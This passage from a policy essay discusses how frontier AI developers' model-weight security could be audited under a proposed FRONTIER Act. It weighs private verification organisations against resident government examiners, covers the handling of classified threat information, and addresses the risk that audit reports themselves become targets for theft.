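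President Trump is another obstacle. He still opposed regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary reviews of frontier models and stated that it didn't authorise mandatory licensing.

His administration has nevertheless restricted particular models. Mills reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get an export licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to foreigners, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users at short notice, so it temporarily disabled both models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. It was concerned about a way around the models' safeguards, not theft of the weights, but the case shows how disruptive a sudden restriction can be. A security regulator would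 need milder powers to use first, such as ordering a developer to disconnect one research cluster.

### Would disclosure be enough?

California and New York require developers to publish their plans, but don't require an audit. The case for stopping there is that developers already have good reasons to protect their valuable property, and that customers, journalists and prosecutors can hold them to published promises. Many developers also have more money and expertise than any regulator. Strict rules could keep small companies out of the market, or slow American developers while their Chinese competitors face no similar standards. Mitch and colleagues take these concerns seriously, but doubt that market incentives are enough to protect against the most capable states.

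A developer may spend too little on security because it doesn't suffer all the harm from a theft. If criminals use stolen weights to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer most of the harm. Requiring all developers to meet the same standard would make a developer in a close race less reluctant to spend on security, but only if someone checked that its competitors were meeting the standard too.

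Disclosure is also a particularly weak check on security, because a developer has to redact the details an outsider would need. Other researchers can often repeat a company's published tests for dangerous answers once the model is available, but they can't find out for themselves whether 20 or 300 people can read its weights. The defence contractors and health care bodies discussed earlier show how wrong an organisation's own account of its security can be.

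The cost of an audit is a stronger objection for small companies than for frontier developers. If a yearly audit costs $1 million, the lower end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for moderate confidence, three years of audits would cost 0.3% of the $1 billion that a developer must spend over three years to count as large under the FRONTIER Act. Strong security measures could also slow research, but that is mostly an argument about how demanding the baseline should be, because a developer that kept a promise to take the same measures would face much the same delay without an audit.

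### Private firms or government staff?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires the IVO. This arrangement is riskier than usual because there are so few clients. If five very large developers split their business among three IVOs, at least one IVO would have only one client, and losing it would mean losing all its income from this work. A large accounting firm can risk annoying a client because it has hundreds of others.

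The bill would require licence applicants to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry and disclose their sources of funding. The Under Secretary could revoke licences and order a further assessment to see whether it reproduces the original findings. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were still independent.

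These safeguards would help, but an organisation that gets its income from AI developers can hardly be financially independent of them. It would be simpler for developers to pay a fee to the Commerce Department, which would choose the IVO and replace it every few years. Under the bill, the department would already collect registration fees from developers.

The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. People who were seriously injured, or the families of those who died, could sue only for wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. There is a reasonable case for this, because one disaster could bankrupt any auditor and few would enter the market without protection. But the protection removes one of the usual penalties for careless work, and the threat of losing a licence may not replace it. If there were only three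 IVOs, revoking one licence would remove a third of the country's auditing capacity, so officials would hesitate to do it.

Government assessors would not have to compete for clients. Because there are few developers, the government could even station examiners permanently at each one, as the NRC does at nuclear power plants, though the FRONTIER Act's audit provisions don't do this. Stationing four at each of 12 developers would take 48 examiners, plus specialists to support them. On-site examiners could notice a new research cluster the week it opened, whereas an IVO might first hear of it months later.

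Resident examiners might gradually adopt the company's view of problems, so the government would need to rotate them. It would also have to pay them competitively. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and given it special hiring powers. That would be enough for 48 well-paid examiners, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money, and CAISI would have had to fund many other duties.

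A mix of private assessors and government staff would probably be the most workable. Private assessors could do the routine checks of settings, access lists and logs, since an industry for this already exists. Government staff could decide which systems are in scope, run the attack tests and repeat a sample of the private assessors' work. They would also be more able to use secret information about the attackers.

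### What an assessor isn't allowed to know

To judge whether a developer could stop a foreign intelligence service, an assessor needs to know how that service operates, and much of that information is classified. Mitch and colleagues suggest two ways to share such information with developers. The government could give security clearances to selected staff or issue "tearlines", declassified extracts that describe a threat without revealing how an agency learned of it.

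Clearances allow a fuller discussion, but cleared staff can't pass the information to colleagues without clearance, and they need a specially secured room to read it. Tearlines can reach everyone who needs them but may leave out the details that make a warning useful. Some interviewees complained that what the government shared was irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that too many agencies were involved. RAND recommends making a single agency the main contact for developers. CAISI is one candidate, but CISA or the NSA may be better suited to work that depends on intelligence.

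Assessors would face the same problem. Suppose an agency learns that a state has tampered with a certain model of network card. An assessor with a clearance could fail a developer that used the card, but couldn't explain why in a report that uncleared staff would read. The government could instead add a rule to the baseline requiring developers to replace those cards by a certain date. Any assessor could then check compliance without knowing the reason for the rule.

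Publishing a rule wouldn't work for every secret. From a published rule against one network card, the state using it would learn that its method had been discovered, so the agency might prefer to stay silent and keep watching. Government testers with clearances could look for the card during an attack test and warn the developer privately. Even a good private assessor's report will be incomplete on threats like this.

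### Auditors as a route to the weights

A thorough audit of weight security produces a list of every copy of the weights, a map of the networks around them, the names of people with access, and a description of the controls that don't work. Stealing the audit report could save an attacker months of reconnaissance.

The FRONTIER Act would create many such documents. Developers and IVOs would have to keep each full report and its supporting material for at least five years. With two reports a year on each client, an IVO with three clients would eventually hold at least 30. The Under Secretary's office would receive the reports on every very large developer, making it an even better target for attackers. Some of the weaknesses described in old reports would be gone, but others could remain because buildings, suppliers and long-serving staff change slowly.

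The bill does offer some protection. It exempts IVO reports from freedom of information requests and requires a secure way to submit them. As in Illinois, a developer can require the yearly auditor to work on the developer's premises and forbid it to take notes or copies. The rules for IVOs are looser. Restrictions on them must be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The clause doesn't mention cybersecurity or national security, though the one for the yearly audit does, so an IVO might reasonably argue that it could take a network map back to its own office.

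If the assessor leaves without notes or copies, nobody can later check whether the findings were justified, and a dishonest developer could replace the evidence. One solution is to keep the evidence in a locked room at the developer's site and let the assessor take away only a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. The code reveals practically nothing useful about a network map, but it will no longer match if the developer changes the map. The government could later reopen the evidence on site and check it against the fingerprints.

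The audit report could have two parts. The first would go to the regulator and give the verdict, the seriousness of each fault and the deadline for fixing it. The second would give the faults' exact locations and technical details, and would stay in a locked room where officials who needed it could read it.

Assessors themselves also need protection, because a foreign intelligence service could bribe or threaten them just as it could a developer's employees. Assessors rarely need direct access to the weights. To check who can read a file, for example, an assessor can watch one of the developer's administrators run the relevant command, then inspect the result. A regulator could forbid assessors from holding any login that can read or copy weights, and require the same background checks for them as for the developer's own security staff. It could also require another assessor to audit the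 IVO's systems against the baseline the IVO applies to its clients, and an IVO that fails that audit shouldn't hold a developer's network maps.
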